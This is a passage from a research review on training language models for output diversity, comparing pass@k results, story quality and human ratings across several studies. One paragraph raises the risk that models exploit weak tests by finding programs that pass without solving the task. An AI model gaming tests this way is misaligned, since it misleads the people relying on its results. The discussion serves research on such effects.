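| Few shared words | 86.5 | 96.3 | 98.4 |
| Low JPlag similarity | 93.2 | 98.9 | 99.3 |

The embedding reward didn't increase its own measure, the Vendi score, which fell from 1.21 to 1.19. JPlag's lead over shared words may be smaller than it looks, because the JPlag model may have had more training than the others. The paper describes these as shorter runs, but the JPlag row is identical to the result of the full-length experiment.

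Raising the temperature was less effective than the penalty. For the model trained on correctness alone, raising it from 1 to 2 increased pass@100 from 90.0% to 92.4% but lowered pass@1. The extra variety from the penalty was also useful because it extended to correct programs, whose average JPlag distance rose from 0.275 to 0.921 for Qwen3-8B on MBPP.

On harder problems, the gains were smaller and appeared mostly when the model had several tries. On TACO, Qwen3-8B's pass@1 rose from 29.2% to 30.3% and its pass@10 from 48.2% to 55.5%. Olmo3-7B's pass@1 fell from 26.3% to 26.0%, and its pass@10 rose by one point. Its results on Code-Contest, a third benchmark, changed just as little.

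Average first-try success can also rise while results on some prompts get worse. Each method has 2,745 before-and-after comparisons, one for each model on each test prompt. Training with the JPlag penalty lowered first-try success in 28.7% of them, about twice the 13.5% for training on correctness alone. The average still rose more with the penalty (16.4 points against 9.5) because the gains on other prompts were larger.

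### Why do some studies find no cost?

Several studies report that quality and diversity rose together: the DARLING paper in chat and mathematics, *Forty Shades of Blue* on open-ended prompts with reasoning off, and Solati Dehkordi and Lampos in short stories.

Variety may help the training itself, because varied attempts at a hard problem are more likely to include one that works. The MBPP results fit this explanation. After training on correctness alone, Qwen3-4B failed all 100 tries on about a tenth of the problems. With the JPlag penalty, it did so on fewer than one in a hundred. The penalty raised average pass@1 over five training runs from 72.3% to 89.8%, so luck is an unlikely explanation, although results varied much more from run to run with the penalty.

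Weak tests could produce the same pattern. A model that tries many different programs is more likely to find one that passes the tests without solving the task, and training would reinforce that program. *Beyond pass@k* lists this risk for all training of this kind but doesn't measure it. Gains were largest on MBPP, which has the simplest tasks, and much smaller on the competition problems.

Sometimes the baseline left room for improvement. In Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, average quality rose almost entirely because more stories had an ending (98.5%, compared with 72.6%). The share that followed the prompt fell slightly, from 99.7% to 98.1%. The same reward without the fiction training fixed the endings just as well but added far less diversity, so the two improvements were separate. The yes-or-no checks also would not show whether the complete stories were duller.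 Similarly, more than half of DARLING's gain over GRPO on AlpacaEval came from dropping the division by the standard deviation.

Judges may also favour unusual writing. Albalak and colleagues' judge rates six qualities for every prompt, including surprise, and one to three more that depend on the prompt. The judge gave 96 to a DARLING joke about a treehouse that admits only squirrels with university credentials and 83 to the old joke about the scarecrow who was outstanding in his field, though many people would prefer the scarecrow joke. If all the qualities count equally, a 30-point rise in surprise alone would add three or four points to the total, nearly as much as GPT-5.4 gained from creative priming. For the model whose score fell to 77.3, the same bias would mean that its other qualities fell even more than the total suggests.

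Finally, some tasks have more good answers than others, and a model can add variety with little loss of quality only where the alternatives are nearly as good as the best answer. *One Model, Many Modes* offers some support for this. At the same level of quality, its prompts were 38% more diverse than those of a rival prompt optimiser on open-ended requests, but only 15% more diverse on mathematics. DQO found the opposite pattern: more weight on diversity lowered quality on open instructions but not on arithmetic. But an arithmetic answer counts as correct regardless of how the model words its working, so in that sense it also has many good versions.

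### What human raters found

Human ratings could show whether readers notice a loss of quality, but few studies have collected the ratings needed to tell. In Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's study, raters found the gated method's stories more varied than DQO's and about equally good. The raters did not see stories from the original model, so the result doesn't show how much quality either method lost compared with that model.

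Wang and colleagues report that human evaluations support their method, which switches between two versions of a model and uses no diversity reward. *One Model, Many Modes* relies mainly on automatic scores and calls for human studies.

*CreativeInstruct* (2026) made the most direct comparison. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on instructions, without a set-level reward, to make its writing more creative. Three annotators compared sets of five outputs from the fine-tuned and original models. They noticed the gains in diversity and creativity, but they agreed about quality less often than chance would predict (kappa = −0.167). The researchers suspected that the sample was too small, dropped quality from the human comparison and used automatic scores instead. If readers disagree this much about which set is better, they may not notice a loss of three points out of 100 on a model judge's scale.
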